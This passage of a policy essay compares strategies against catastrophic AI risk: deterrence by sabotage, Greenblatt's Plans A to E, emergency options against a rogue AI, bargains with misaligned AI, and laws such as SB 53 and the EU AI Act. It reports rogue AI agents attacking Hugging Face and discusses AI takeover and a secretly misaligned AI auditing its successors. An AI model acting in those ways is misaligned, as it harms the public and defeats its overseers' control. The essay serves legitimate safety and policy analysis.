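That government's next step should depend on why the talks failed. If both sides wanted a deal but could not check each other's compliance, better verification might revive it, and some of the equipment still needed for this could be ready within two years. If the rival did not want a deal, a threat may change its mind, but at a considerable risk of war. Sanctions helped bring Iran to the 2015 nuclear agreement, but the United States withdrew from it in 2018, and in 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites.

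### Deterrence by sabotage

The best-known version of the threat appears in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then headed Scale AI, which prepares training data. They argue that the major powers are already close to a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power refrains from attacking because the other could destroy it in return.

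The argument starts from the same premise as the Manhattan Trap. An American project to build superintelligence would endanger China whether it succeeded or the Americans lost control of the superintelligence, so China has a reason to stop it.

China would probably begin by spying on the developers. Next it could sabotage training runs in ways that look like ordinary faults, because training is unpredictable enough to hide much tampering. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on the data centres' cooling or power supply, and then use missiles. American leaders would foresee this and decide not to start, or to go slowly enough that China did not feel threatened. China would have the same reason for restraint if it were ahead.

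Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that the United States could protect such a project. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. Building one underground would take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and spies and hackers could still get in.

Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state acts before its rival's project is finished. The state therefore doesn't need weapons that can survive a first strike, but it does need to know what the rival is building and how far along the project is.

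Each side must also be able to disable the other's project in time, and both must understand how far the other is willing to escalate. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest several ways to maintain these conditions. States would tell each other in advance which actions would provoke which response. They would build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and agree not to fortify them, much as the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences against nuclear missiles. They would admit inspectors, so that nobody bombed a data centre that was only running chatbots. They would also keep large numbers of chips away from terrorists and reckless governments, who might not be deterred.

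Barnett and Scher (2025) point out in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that one condition for deterrence is that AI companies' security be good enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model but poor enough for a rival government to get in. They think rivals can probably see and sabotage frontier projects at present, because training takes many thousands of advanced chips. If training comes to require far fewer chips, projects will be easier to hide, which would weaken both deterrence and any treaty based on counting chips.

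### Objections to sabotage

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and his Center for AI Safety colleague Adam Khoja reply to the main criticisms.

David Abecassis, who helped write MIRI's draft treaty, objects that recursive self-improvement might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before a rival could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months to years. That is somewhat reassuring for now, but Forethought's figures suggest that the process could shorten from a year to about two weeks once the world has a hundred times as much computing power. The time available for sabotage would then depend on how quickly companies build data centres.

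Other critics say there is no clear red line, because AI research is automated gradually and no single event is as unmistakable as a nuclear strike. Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully autonomous AI research as the line, and they also argue that a vague line can deter. American generals have hinted that they might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested how severe an attack would have to be. The comparison is only partly convincing, because everyone would notice if the American power grid went down, while a gradual increase in automation is harder to spot. Claude was already writing more than 80% of Anthropic's code by June 2026, and it is hard to say what further increase should trigger an attack.

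Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, argue that the threat of sabotage may not give a state a reason to stop its project. The state loses the project whether it gives it up or has it sabotaged. If the two losses are equal, it may as well continue, because it might succeed. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state determined to continue would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down, and that its persistence would reveal its intentions. On their account, MAIM delays such a state and warns the others, but may not deter the state from continuing.

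The most serious worry is war. A government might attack too early because of poor intelligence, or the victim might mistake covert sabotage for the start of a larger attack. Hendrycks and Khoja say that any race to superintelligence creates this danger, even if no one has heard of MAIM, and that clear warnings and inspections would reduce it. This is a good answer to someone who would otherwise accept an unrestrained race, but a weaker one to someone who would rather let a rival proceed than risk a nuclear war.

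### How likely deterrence is to work

Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, one of the critics, has put rough numbers on the argument. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, divides it into three claims and estimates each on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

- China will expect to lose almost all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70%).
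- China will then take action that delays American AI by at least six months (about 60%).
- The United States will back down rather than risk a world war (about 60%).

Multiplying the three gives a 25% chance that deterrence works. The same estimates also show how it could fail.

| Outcome | Chance |
|---|---|
| China does not expect to lose its power | 30% |
| China expects to, but does not cause a serious delay | 28% |
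| China causes a serious delay and the United States does not back down | 17% |
| China causes a serious delay and the United States backs down | 25% |

For every three cases in which deterrence works, there are about two in which China attacks American AI projects and the United States refuses to back down. Such a crisis could start a nuclear war, though not all of them would. Compared with the example in the long-shot test, which had a 5% chance of success, sabotage is much more likely both to succeed and to backfire terribly.

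One of the strongest reasons for China to hold back from war is that it may be able to keep up with the United States. If Chinese companies can follow closely behind, perhaps by stealing American models, the United States may never gain a decisive advantage, and China would have nothing worth going to war to prevent. Delaney counts this against the second claim but notes that China has fewer chips, so it might fall behind even with the same models.

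Delaney separates the prediction that states will behave this way from the recommendation that they should. Someone who thinks alignment is nearly impossible without a long pause may accept some missile strikes to get one, while someone who thinks a nuclear winter would be as bad as losing control of AI should want fewer threats. Supporters of deterrence should want data centres to remain exposed and AI companies to stop short of the tightest possible security, but people who would rather the United States won the race should want hardened data centres and tighter security.

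The AI Futures Project's Plan A includes a form of MAIM to enforce an existing deal. Without a deal, there are no inspectors who can tell either side whether the project it fears is real.

### Showing restraint

A leading state could also reduce the danger of a preventive attack by making its rivals less afraid. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) proposes that the United States show it would not use AI to destroy or subjugate other states, even if it could. Unlike unilateral restraint, this commitment would not require the country to slow its AI development.

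But rivals care about what the United States will do after it has become far more powerful. A promise that is risky to break today might carry almost no risk then, because no other country could punish the United States for breaking it. Different people may also be in charge by then, or having that much power may change the current leaders.

Making a large sacrifice now doesn't show that a state has good intentions. In most disputes, a state that makes a sacrifice shows that it cares more than a state that would not. Here an aggressive state has even more reason to make the sacrifice than a peaceful one, since it needs to avoid an attack until it is strong enough to dominate everyone. Patell and Guest consider collateral that a state recovers only if it keeps its word more promising. For example, the United States could place valuable assets with a third party and forfeit them if it attacked.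 Even this may not be enough, because world domination could be worth more than anything it deposited.

A stronger commitment would make the attack impossible. American developers could train their systems to refuse to help overthrow a foreign government or build a successor without the same safeguard. But nobody can yet make AI refuse reliably, and China would have to confirm that the United States had no secret system without the safeguard. An AI that resists changes to its instructions is also dangerous if those instructions contain a mistake, so the safeguard could increase the risk of losing control.

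Patell and Guest accept that no available measure would fully reassure a rival that was certain the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage over it. But they argue that real governments will be much less certain, so partial reassurance may be enough. Suppose Chinese leaders think there is a 50% chance that superintelligence could give any state a decisive advantage, a 60% chance that, if so, the United States would gain it first, and a 50% chance that it would then use the advantage to destroy their government. Multiplying these estimates gives a 15% risk that the United States destroys their government. If the leaders would attack at any risk above 10%, lowering the last estimate to 30% would reduce the overall risk to 9% and prevent the attack.

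The more modest measures include regular diplomacy and writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave. These measures would have to cover private companies too. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the best human players at Go, Chinese military researchers treated its abilities as part of American state power, though a company had built it.

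Hendrycks and Khoja claim that states cannot trust a rival with superintelligence. Patell and Guest reply that Hendrycks and Khoja did not consider whether the leading state could earn some trust. But restraint can address only half of the fear that drives MAIM. A promise about how Americans would use a superintelligent system would not reassure a government that expects them to lose control of it. The United States would also have to show that it was being careful, and slower AI development would be better evidence of that than a pledge about sovereignty.

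### Plans A to E

How much safety work anyone can do without an agreement depends on who is willing to support it. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, ranks plans by how much political will they need. Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies how to keep misaligned AI under control, and he later helped write the AI Futures Project's Plan A. That project's labels for plans differ slightly from his.

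| Plan | Who makes the effort | Time gained for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | The major powers, under a strong international agreement | About 10 years |
| B | The US government, which secures a lead over other countries | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading company, which spends its own lead | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company that mostly ignores it | Hardly any |
| E | Almost nobody | None |

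Under Plan C, the company would use its few months to make its AI systems trustworthy enough to take over the safety work, by makeshift methods if necessary. Under Plan D, the team would have only a small share of the company's computing power and would try to get as much safety research as possible out of the company's models before more dangerous ones arrived. In a Plan E world there is no such team to help, so the best use of effort is to persuade people to care.

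Greenblatt estimated the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A, about 45% under Plan D and 75% under Plan E, with Plans B and C between A and D. These figures are one researcher's judgement and cover only takeover, so a plan that prevents a takeover could still end in war or tyranny.

Moving from Plan E to Plan D requires no treaty, law or even a sympathetic chief executive. On these figures, a few people with a modest budget inside each company would reduce the risk by 30 points, almost as much as the 38 points separating Plan D from a decade of international cooperation. That seems a lot to expect from a small team, but even a third of that reduction would be hard to achieve for less money. Greenblatt concludes that people should mainly work on making Plans C and D go better, and that staff and leaders at AI companies therefore matter a great deal.

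He has since become less optimistic about cooperation. By July 2026 he put the risk under Plan A at about 19%, while leaving Plan D at about 45%. The long-shot example used 45% for the risk without an attempt and 7% for the risk after a successful one. If the 7% is replaced with 19%, a 5% chance of success lowers the expected risk by only 1.3 points. The chance of backfire still raises it by 1.5, so the attempt is no longer worth making. A supporter of the attempt could answer that a joint halt would achieve more than Plan A, but would then have to explain why the halt would last.

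### Four scenarios

Barnett and Scher, both at MIRI, sort possible futures into four scenarios by what governments do. In the first, countries build an "off switch", meaning the laws, inspectors and equipment they would need to stop AI development, and eventually use it. In the second, the United States runs a national project to reach superintelligence first and control everyone else's AI. In the third, called "light-touch", governments leave most decisions to the companies. In the fourth, states keep one another's AI weak by threatening sabotage, as in MAIM. Barnett and Scher rate each scenario on four dangers.

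| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

"Harmful lock-in" means bad values or a bad regime become permanent. A national project scores worst on lock-in because so few people would control the result. It still scores well on misuse because a government would guard its models closely.

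MIRI's *Summary* (2026) concludes that only a halt avoids an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. The ratings support this, but they apply to a halt that countries have already set up. They leave out the chance that the attempt fails and what happens if a halt collapses after three years. Barnett and Scher list the difficulty of implementing a halt as a separate drawback. *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* praises their report for considering several futures and reads it as showing that a halt depends on the fewest conditions. But a plan with fewer conditions is not necessarily more likely to work. A plan that needs one condition with a 5% chance of being met is less likely to succeed than a plan that needs four independent conditions with an 80% chance each, which has about a 41% chance of meeting them all.

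Without an agreement, only the last three rows of the table remain, and none of those options is best on every danger. Threatened sabotage does best on loss of control because it slows everyone down, but it ties with a national project for the worst rating on war. Light-touch carries less risk of war, but it is the worst of the three on misuse and as bad as a national project on loss of control. A national project is no better than sabotage on any of the four dangers, so on these ratings nobody should choose it over sabotage. Its supporters would dispute the ratings, particularly the assumption that the United States could not control what it built. MIRI thinks that even a victorious America would soon lose power to its own systems.

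Barnett and Scher do not expect a light-touch approach to last, because governments will want more control as AI becomes important to their armies and economies. In April 2026, MIRI still described governments' approach as light-touch. Since then, the Trump administration has held back several models, which is a small step away from that approach, though not obviously towards a halt.

Governments can start building an off switch without agreeing on whether to use it, which may be the most useful idea in the report. A single country could register its own large data centres, learn how to shut them down quickly, and later connect its system to other countries' systems. This resembles Carlsmith's proposal to build the brakes, and would also help in an emergency.

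### Spending a lead and hardening society

Under Plan C, a company can use its lead for safety work without its rivals' permission. It needs to choose the right moment, because a lead of six months allows only six months of delay in total.

*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* recommends that a company pause late, once its AI systems are just capable enough to take over safety work from people. By then, the company may no longer be sure it can control its models, so a more cautious rule would be to pause before it loses that assurance. The roadmap recommends accepting some extra danger because a company that pauses early may have no time left when it has to decide whether to trust its AI with the work. A company might do things differently in some cases, such as when it has a large lead.

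Bostrom's model from earlier suggests that a short lead achieves little if safety work goes at an ordinary pace. If the work removes a fifth of the remaining risk each year, nine months reduce a 45% risk to about 38%, three years to 23% and ten years to about 5%. Plan C therefore depends on safety work going much faster than this, which is possible only if AI does most of it. People most need the plan to work if that AI is secretly misaligned, but that is also when the plan is riskiest, because the AI would be checking its own successors.

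Another approach is to prepare society to withstand an AI attack. Governments and companies can fix security flaws in important software, isolate the controls of power stations and water systems from the internet, and stockpile protective equipment against pandemics. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* discusses a RAND paper whose goal is to protect American infrastructure even from superintelligence. If this worked, it would do more than solving alignment would, because it would also protect society from terrorists or companies that use a perfectly obedient AI to attack or seize power.

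Hardening works only if defence keeps up with attack, and in some fields it probably doesn't. Barnett and Scher think that biological weapons are much easier to make than to defend against. Hendrycks and colleagues see the same imbalance in cyberattacks on infrastructure. So it would be unwise to rely on hardening for protection against superintelligence. It is much more promising against weaker systems and people who misuse them, and it would be worth paying for even if superintelligence never arrived. It also provokes nobody, as long as governments harden hospitals and power grids and not the data centres of a secret superintelligence project.

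### An AI out of control

If prevention fails, someone will have to try to stop the system. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise, run four times by RAND, in which players acting as the president's senior security advisers responded to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They had to work out what the attack meant for national security, discuss possible actions and recommend one.

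The first of those tasks may be the hardest. Even OpenAI did not realise at first that the agents attacking Hugging Face were its own. A rogue system could look like a foreign attack, and a government that blamed another country might start a war with it. Emergency plans therefore need a quick way for companies to tell governments about missing or misbehaving systems, and for governments to tell each other. The new channel between the United States and China could help.

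How to shut down an AI system depends on how far it has spread. If it runs in one company's data centres, staff can cut the power and the network connections, provided they have practised and the system doesn't control the switches. If it has copied itself to thousands of computers around the world, the only options left are drastic.

Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examines three of these for RAND, chosen because one country might be able to carry them out quickly by itself:

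- A nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere produces an electromagnetic pulse that damages power grids and electronics over a wide area.
- Shutting down the global internet would prevent the system from spreading or coordinating its copies.
- A specialised "tool AI" could attack the rogue system or compete with it for computing power.

According to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), the study found none of the last-ditch strategies reliable. Each is very uncertain, hard to carry out and likely to cause enormous damage of its own.

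Delaney seems to disagree about the first, since he expects a few such explosions to set back a rival's AI programme by years. Both views can be right, because delaying a programme only requires destroying most of its equipment, while a rogue AI may recover from a single surviving copy. If an attack has a 99% chance of destroying each copy and there are 100 copies in separate places, the chance of destroying all of them is about 37%. With 1,000 copies, it is less than one in 20,000. The attack would also cut off electricity to the people it was meant to save, and many would die as hospitals and food supplies failed.

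The other two options have similar weaknesses. No single switch turns off the internet, and a system that expected a shutdown could prepare to operate without it. A tool AI powerful enough to defeat the rogue system might be dangerous too, and people would have to release it in a hurry. These options still have some value if the alternative is extinction, because a bad chance is better than none. But a government could hardly be sure that extinction was the alternative, and the unilateralist's curse is at its worst when several governments can each act on their own judgement.

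Emergency planning is therefore most valuable for the hours before a system has spread. Barnett and Scher list questions that still need research, including what emergency plans would be suitable for companies and governments.

### Bargains and a Hail Mary

People might also try to make a deal with a misaligned AI. A system with goals its developers did not intend might do better by cooperating if it is too weak to be sure of taking control. It could disclose those goals, help with safety research or report other misaligned systems, and receive something it values in return.

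*Option control* sets out what such a deal requires. People must actually follow through on the payment, the AI must have enough evidence that they will, and the payment must be large enough to change its decision while still being worth making. Suppose that taking control is worth 100 to the AI, a failed attempt is worth nothing, and it thinks an attempt has a 10% chance of success. An attempt is then worth 10 to it. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that people will keep their side of the deal, they must offer something worth more than 20. If it instead thinks an attempt has a 60% chance of success, they must offer more than 120, which is more than control itself is worth to it.

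A bargain works only while the AI is still fairly weak, and only if it wants something people can reasonably give. *Option control* says the hardest part is offering the AI enough. It is most hopeful about things the AI wants soon, such as better working conditions, because a takeover would come too late to provide them. Developers also regularly test models in invented situations, so a model might reasonably suspect that a generous offer is another test. Companies could build trust by making small promises to their models now and keeping them.

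In a 2014 paper, *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, Bostrom proposed a "Hail Mary", named after the long, desperate pass at the end of an American football game, for people who are about to create a superintelligent AI and have no idea how to give it human values. They might build it to do what other superintelligences, elsewhere in the universe, would want it to do. If some other civilisations had solved the problem that humans had not, their systems might want humanity to survive, or at least to keep a small share of the universe's resources.

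The idea depends on such superintelligences existing, or at least on the AI thinking they probably do, and on enough of them being kind to strangers. The AI would have to work out their wishes without ever observing them. Defining a superintelligence and pointing an AI at its wishes must also be easier than defining what humans want, which Bostrom hoped might be true because human values are so complicated. But a developer who could make an AI reliably defer to distant minds that nobody has contacted could probably make it defer to its developers.

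## How last-ditch strategies compare with incremental regulation

Legislators have begun to regulate frontier developers incrementally. California and the European Union already have laws in force, and Amodei has proposed a stronger one for the United States. These laws are much easier to achieve than a joint halt, but they do much less to reduce catastrophic risk.

### California's SB 53

Before SB 53, California's legislature passed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. He then asked a group of experts to develop a framework for frontier models, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The result was SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Winshell (2025) reports in *California’s AI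 Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that industry lobbying weakened the final version.

The law covers developers that train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk that one incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. They must publish a report with each new model and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts lives in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who report dangers. The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

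SB 53 requires companies to follow frameworks that they write themselves. A company that breaks its framework can face a penalty, but it can also change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law does not require a pause, so it did not prevent Anthropic from dropping its pause pledge in February. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest of the large developers.

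The Hugging Face incident exposed a gap in SB 53, which counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. OpenAI's agents had hurt nobody. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, called the gap a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

Other states have copied the approach. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that New York and Illinois now also have laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Newsom had described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

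### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Any company that offers such a model in the EU must document it, publish a summary of its training data and have a policy on copyright. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

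The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and order a model off the market. For models already on sale in August 2025, companies have until August 2027 to comply.

A voluntary code of practice explains how to meet the stricter duties. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it in 2025, while Meta refused. The code asks companies to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days, so it would probably cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face even if nobody was hurt.

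The act's main weakness here is that its duties apply to models that companies put on the market. Recursive self-improvement would rely on models that a company uses internally and may never sell. It is unclear how far the act covers those models.

### Amodei's five principles

In June 2026, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency had been the right first step while the risks were still hard to define, but that binding rules were now needed. He proposed that frontier models go through outside testing, as aircraft do, and that the government be able to block the ones that fail. He thought stricter measures might become necessary, perhaps soon, but did not want to call for them prematurely.

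Five months later he proposed some of them. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, summarises the five principles for a federal law:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the government could block releases, internal use or training.
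- Every frontier company would give embedded evaluators roughly the access that employees have.
- A "speed limit" would prevent full recursive self-improvement, with no human involvement.
- The law would moderate how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

The speed limit is the newest idea. After training a model that is significantly more capable than earlier ones, a company would have to wait before using it to improve future models. The wait would be 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could lengthen it substantially. If a company finished such a model on 1 March and the wait was 90 days, its researchers would have to use older models to work on the next one until 30 May. The company could still sell the new model in the meantime if it passed the tests.

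No legislature has adopted the five principles. Anthropic has begun to follow parts of them voluntarily, but its own waiting period is only 14 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The company also postponed the main training of its next model from November to January. It used the time to improve security, and found and fixed more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems.

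In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, estimates what these measures would achieve. The project's model generously assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
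| 60 to 90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The delays are short partly because researchers keep working with older models while they wait. The six-week postponement of training delays dangerous capabilities even less, by only two or three days in Lifland's model, because the rest of the company's research continues. He thinks this figure is a slight underestimate.

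### Five points of comparison

The table compares a law along the lines of Amodei's principles with a treaty that halts development. The numbers are illustrative.

| | Regulation | Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Risk removed if it works | 2 points | 35 points |
| Chance of adoption | 50% | 5% |
| Time needed | One to five years | Months to set up, but perhaps years to negotiate |
| Dependence on other countries | Can start in one country, but rivals limit how far it can go | Needs at least the United States and China |
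| Harm if it fails | Usually small and reversible | Possibly severe |

The 2 points roughly match the risk reduction from Lifland's delays. In Bostrom's model, if safety work removes a fifth of the remaining risk each year, a two-month delay lowers a 45% risk by 1.6 points and a five-month delay by 4. Testing and embedded evaluators might lower the risk further, but nobody has measured by how much. SB 53 alone causes no delay, so it probably lowers the risk by less. The treaty's 35 points are close to the 38 in the long-shot example, but Greenblatt's more pessimistic figures for Plan A would give only 26.

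A 50% chance of adoption seems generous for the next two years. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January and have promised to make AI a priority. But Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs whom Stanton interviewed, expects the Trump administration to veto anything they pass, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy, is more hopeful that some Republicans will cooperate. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) notes that there were still no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay. The chance of a treaty is harder to estimate, but American opposition to global governance of AI keeps it low.

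Regulation can be slow too. SB 53 took effect less than a year after it was introduced, but about two years after Wiener introduced SB 1047. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could not fine a developer of general-purpose models until August 2026, by which time AI agents had attacked other companies. A treaty might take effect faster than that if both governments were frightened enough, but the verification equipment would still take time to build.

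Carlsmith is comparatively optimistic about domestic regulation because a national government already has the power to make competing companies follow the same rules. It can do this without other countries' agreement, and no equivalent power exists between states. Carlsmith thinks a company that might kill everyone should have to make a safety case at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight, and get a neutral third party to approve it.

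But such a rule can last only as long as the American lead over China. Amodei hopes to protect that lead with tighter export controls, better security and measures against distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). Lifland doubts that this is enough. The AI Futures Project thinks it will take many years to learn how to align superintelligence, and the American lead is far shorter than that. The project would prefer that the United States pause AI research immediately, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then make an intense effort to negotiate a slowdown. If China refused, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without losing.

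A failed regulation usually does less harm than a failed last-ditch strategy, because legislators can amend a bad law. The exception is a weak law that blocks a stronger one. SB 53 gives way to federal law where the two conflict. A bipartisan draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Three years is a long time to wait if superintelligence could arrive within that period. Amodei wants any federal law to set minimum requirements that states can add to. Mowshowitz strongly agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), at least for rules on frontier models.

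### The comparison in numbers

If incremental regulation has a 50% chance of reducing catastrophic risk by 2 percentage points, its expected reduction is 1 point. A treaty with a 5% chance of reducing the risk by 35 points has an expected reduction of 1.75 points. Before counting any harm, the treaty is the better bet, even though it will almost certainly fail.

People don't have to choose only one, however, and each may affect the other. Suppose that working on regulation changes the chance of a treaty:

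| Effect of regulation on the treaty | Chance of a treaty | Value of the treaty | Value of regulation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 1.75 | 1.00 | 2.75 |
| Helps | 8% | 2.80 | 1.00 | 3.80 |
| Hinders | 2% | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.70 |

If regulation raises the treaty's chance to 8%, the value of regulation doubles, rising by about 1 point. If it lowers the chance to 2%, the loss slightly exceeds the 1 point regulation contributes, and people would have done better to work on the treaty alone. Regulation breaks even at a treaty chance of about 2.1%.

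These figures assume that the effect occurs whether or not the regulation passes, as it might if the campaign itself used up politicians' attention. If the effect occurs only when the regulation passes, the gain and the loss are both half as large. Regulation would then still have a net benefit of about half a point in the bad case.

The treaty campaign's effect on regulation matters much less than its effect on the chance of a treaty. Raising the chance of a treaty by one percentage point reduces risk by 0.35 points, while raising the chance of regulation by the same amount reduces it by 0.02. Even if calls for a halt made regulation impossible, risk would rise by 1 point, which is less than the treaty would reduce it.

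The risk of backfire could reverse the ranking. In the long-shot example, the attempt had a 10% chance of adding 15 points of risk, an expected loss of 1.5 points. If the same loss applies here, the treaty is worth 0.25 points, well below regulation, and the total in the bad case falls to 0.2 points. Someone who thinks a clumsy push for a treaty is that likely to backfire should favour regulation, unless regulation hinders the treaty.

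Nobody knows these numbers well enough to rank the two approaches with confidence. But it seems possible to learn something about whether modest measures lead to stronger ones or replace them.

### Treaties that began weakly

Scher and colleagues drafted the most demanding treaty, but they include a plan to reach it in stages. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration, a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on targets such as power grids and hospitals, and limited disclosures about chips. Next they would set up secure channels between senior officials, tell each other every year about their most consequential AI systems, and give notice of very large training runs. After that, they would negotiate limits and test the equipment for checking them before moving to the full agreement.

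Much of this resembles incremental regulation between states. Scher and colleagues also list steps a government could take at home now, including a standing team to assess models, regular private briefings from AI companies, and plans for responding to incidents. The channel for AI incidents that the two countries agreed to in September is a small part of the second stage, although they have not completed the first.

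A staged plan leaves time for AI to improve before the limits take effect. If each of the first three stages takes a year, and the computation needed to train a given system keeps falling by a factor of three annually, training would need a 27th as much computation by the time the limits begin. A hidden cluster that now needs ten months to train a forbidden system would then need about 11 days.

History offers examples of weak agreements that grew and others that did not.

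| Weak beginning | What followed | Time between |
|---|---|---|
| Ozone convention, 1985: research, but no required cuts | Agreement to end production of the main ozone-destroying chemicals, 1990 | 5 years |
| SALT I, 1972: limits on American and Soviet missile launchers | START I, 1991: large cuts in long-range nuclear weapons | 19 years |
| Trade agreement (GATT), 1947 | Agreement to create the World Trade Organization, 1994 | 47 years |
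| Climate convention, 1992: no binding targets | Paris Agreement, 2015: countries set their own targets, and world emissions stayed far above their 1992 level | 23 years |
| Biological weapons ban, 1972: no inspections | Still no inspections | 54 years so far |

The ozone case is the most encouraging. The United States banned most aerosol sprays containing ozone-depleting chemicals in 1978, years before any treaty. When American manufacturers later faced the prospect of further rules at home, they supported international limits, which would also bind their foreign competitors. An American speed limit on AI could work in the same way, because companies that had to wait 90 days would want Chinese companies to wait too. But they might lobby to repeal the limit instead. The ozone negotiations were also easier because few companies made the chemicals and substitutes were on the way, whereas superintelligence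 has no obvious substitute that its developers would be equally happy to sell.

All the other successes in the table took much longer than the time people worried about AI think is left. A good record of compliance with a modest agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems that governments would comply with a demanding one. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argue in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that states often keep treaties because the treaties require little more than the states would have done anyway. For example, two governments could faithfully report AI incidents to each other without being willing to switch off their data centres.

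Taking these steps in sequence is most useful when an early step builds something that a later one needs. Embedded evaluators could later check whether companies are complying with a slowdown, and an agency that can block one model already has the staff and legal powers to enforce a wider limit. A rule that only requires companies to publish documents builds much less of this capacity, though it may help outsiders notice when something is wrong.

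### Do radical demands help moderate ones?

People who campaign for a ban often hope that they will at least make ordinary regulation look reasonable. Sociologists call this result a positive radical flank effect. The effect is negative when radicals discredit everyone who shares their cause.

The classic study, Haines's *Black Radicalization and the Funding of Civil Rights* (1984), supports the hopeful version. It found that donations to moderate American civil rights groups increased as more militant ones became prominent. Recent work on climate protest also supports it. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024) surveyed people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted a major motorway, and found that greater awareness of the group was associated with more support for the moderate organisation Friends of the Earth.

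Neither study separates radical methods from radical aims. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) does, in two online experiments with 2,772 people. A radical group increased support for a moderate one if it used extreme methods, such as destroying property, because the moderates looked less extreme by comparison. A radical agenda alone had no such effect. Campaigners for an AI treaty mostly have a radical aim and conventional methods, so this research suggests they neither help nor hurt moderate regulation very much. The findings are not a good reason for them to turn to sabotage, which would lose them support even if it helped more moderate groups.

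California's experience fits the hopeful story, though it is only one case. The governor vetoed SB 1047, and a weaker bill by the same senator became law a year later. The governor may have wanted to show that he had acted after the veto. But the state might have passed a disclosure law without SB 1047, and perhaps even a stronger one if the fight over that bill had not left the industry better organised.

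These studies measure how radicals affect moderates, and in the numerical example that effect is worth very little. They don't address the more important question of whether moderate rules make a treaty more likely. The history of treaties is a better guide to that than research on protest.

### Do modest rules breed complacency?

The main worry is that a new law lets politicians and voters feel they have dealt with the problem. Some experimental evidence for this comes from climate policy. In *Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (2019), Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein asked people about a carbon tax and a "nudge" that would enrol households in green electricity unless they opted out. In six experiments, including one with people involved in making policy, support for the tax fell when the nudge was also on offer. The nudge seemed to give people hope of solving the problem cheaply.

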